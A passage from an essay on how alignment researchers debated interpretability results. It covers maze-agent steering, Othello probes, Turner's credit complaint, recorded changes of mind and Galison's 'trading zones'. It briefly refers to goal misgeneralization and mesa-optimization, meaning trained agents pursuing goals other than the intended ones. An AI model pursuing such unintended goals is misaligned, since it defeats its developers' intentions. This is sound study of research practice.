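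The maze paper also claims to be, as far as its authors know, "the first to interpret a non-toy policy network". I think this is too strong. Hilton's group had interpreted a CoinRun network three years earlier, and the maze paper cites that work in the sentence before the claim. Hilton's network played a more varied game than the maze and played it well, so I don't see why it would count as a toy. The second half of the claim, that the maze paper was the first to locate representations of a goal, is easier to defend. A few sentences comparing the two studies would have been more useful than the citation.

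### Answers in the comments

Much of the debate is missing from reference lists because alignment researchers often argue in comments under online posts. Dan Braun's warning about correlated features led Turner's group to reanalyze its regression and drop one of its findings. Another reader asked why the cheese's distance from the corner should matter so much to a convolutional network. The group replied with heat maps showing how often the mouse found the cheese at different positions across 10,000 mazes. The disputes over beliefs and motivations, and over whether inductive biases only break ties, also took place in comments.

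People in this community therefore answered each other's claims fairly often, but rarely in papers. For example, Turner's main argument against the view that training selects for reward directly concerns how people interpret Langosco's agents, but he made it in a comment, so someone who read only the two papers would not find it.

Comments are quick and let critics influence work before it is finished, but they make it hard to tell which objections an author has accepted. For example, Turner's online concession about the straight-line effect does not appear in the main text of the later paper.

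### Turner's complaint about credit

In 2024 Turner wrote that the maze paper and the GPT-2 steering paper were "under-cited/-credited" in the growing field of activation engineering, and asked people to cite them. Three later steering papers, *Angular Steering* (2025), *SteerVLM* (2025) and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), cite the GPT-2 paper. These citations suggest that it is now a standard reference, but they don't show whether his complaint was fair when he made it.

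Researchers who work only with language models have less reason to cite the maze paper. It led Turner to try steering GPT-2, but Subramani's group had already steered a language model, and a paper about chatbots can explain its method without mentioning the maze experiments. A fair count of missing citations would need a rule for when an author should cite earlier work.

The current version of the GPT-2 paper from Turner's group, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), cites the maze paper and Subramani's work as reasons to expect steering to work best in the middle layers. But the maze group published results for only one layer, so those results cannot show that other layers work less well.

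More citations would give Turner credit, but they would not necessarily lead researchers to engage more with rival frameworks. An author can cite activation addition as a technique without having an opinion on shard theory, just as the maze paper cites Hilton without discussing his results.

### Changes of mind on record

Few of these researchers have written that another group's result changed their mind, and even fewer have said by how much.

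Nanda is the most explicit about how the results changed his views. Li's edits shifted his view somewhat toward a nonlinear representation, and his own analysis shifted it back. He was also skeptical of most attempts to read a network's internals, particularly without a well-understood example to check them against, but was "pleasantly surprised" by how well linear probes worked. The directions his probe found in one layer even worked for editing the network's representation of the board two layers earlier. He described these changes in his views only with words such as "moderate" and "mildly", so nobody can calculate how much any result changed them.

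Wattenberg's change of mind has to be inferred from his name on the second paper. He does not seem to have said how confident he was in a nonlinear representation before Nanda's result, or what he believed afterwards about networks in general. In the first paper, Li and colleagues conclude that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way". Anyone who reads only that paper will learn the description that Wattenberg later helped to correct. Yuan and Søgaard avoid this problem by citing both studies and presenting the second as following from the first.

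Turner recorded numbers. When he raised his probability for language models from 35% to 65%, he multiplied the odds by

(0.65 / 0.35) / (0.35 / 0.65) = 3.4

so he treated what he had learned as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.4. He did not say how much of this came from other groups' work and how much from his own group's results.

At his most pessimistic, he gave the method a 30% chance of working on agents that play Atari games, but a 40% chance of matching Hilton's buzzsaw edit. He explained the higher figure by saying "we know something like this is possible", presumably because Hilton's group had done it. If so, Hilton's result raised his estimate by roughly 10 percentage points, though the two forecasts differ in other ways too.

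All these changes concern representations and techniques. No prominent critic or supporter of shard theory seems to have written that the maze results moved them closer to the other side's view.

### Trading zones

The historian of science Peter Galison uses "trading zone" for a setting in which groups with different theories cooperate on particular tasks without agreeing on what the work ultimately means. He borrowed the idea from anthropologists who studied trade between peoples who valued the same goods for different reasons. In his examples from physics, theorists, experimenters and engineers developed simplified languages to work together on projects such as radar.

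Steering vectors best fit the description of a test object shared by rival theories. Rimsky's paper on steering Llama 2, which both *Angular Steering* and *SteerVLM* cite, lists Hubinger and Turner as its last two authors. Hubinger led the work that defined mesa-optimization, and Turner helped develop shard theory. They could agree on how to compute a vector and measure its effect without settling what goals a trained network has. The name "activation addition" also let people discuss the technique without accepting Turner's theory.

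Langosco and colleagues first called their result an "objective robustness failure", a term Hubinger had used. They switched to Shah's "goal misgeneralization" so that the field would not have two names for the same thing, and they thanked both Hubinger and Shah for their guidance. The new name helped people who disagreed about mesa-optimization discuss the same agents, though it did nothing to resolve their disagreement.

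The maze agent was less of a trading zone because the published exchange went only one way. The two sides working on Othello ended up agreeing on the disputed point, which goes beyond what a trading zone requires.

The Othello researchers may have found it easier to agree because their views were never very different. Olah and Wattenberg had already coauthored a 2022 study of how networks store features, which Nanda and colleagues cite. The Othello researchers disagreed about one network, but they probably had much the same idea of what would count as a linear representation, and they could quickly test who was right with a probe. Supporters of shard theory and of the consequentialist description also knew each other and read each other's posts, but they had no agreed test for whether a mouse has one goal or several.
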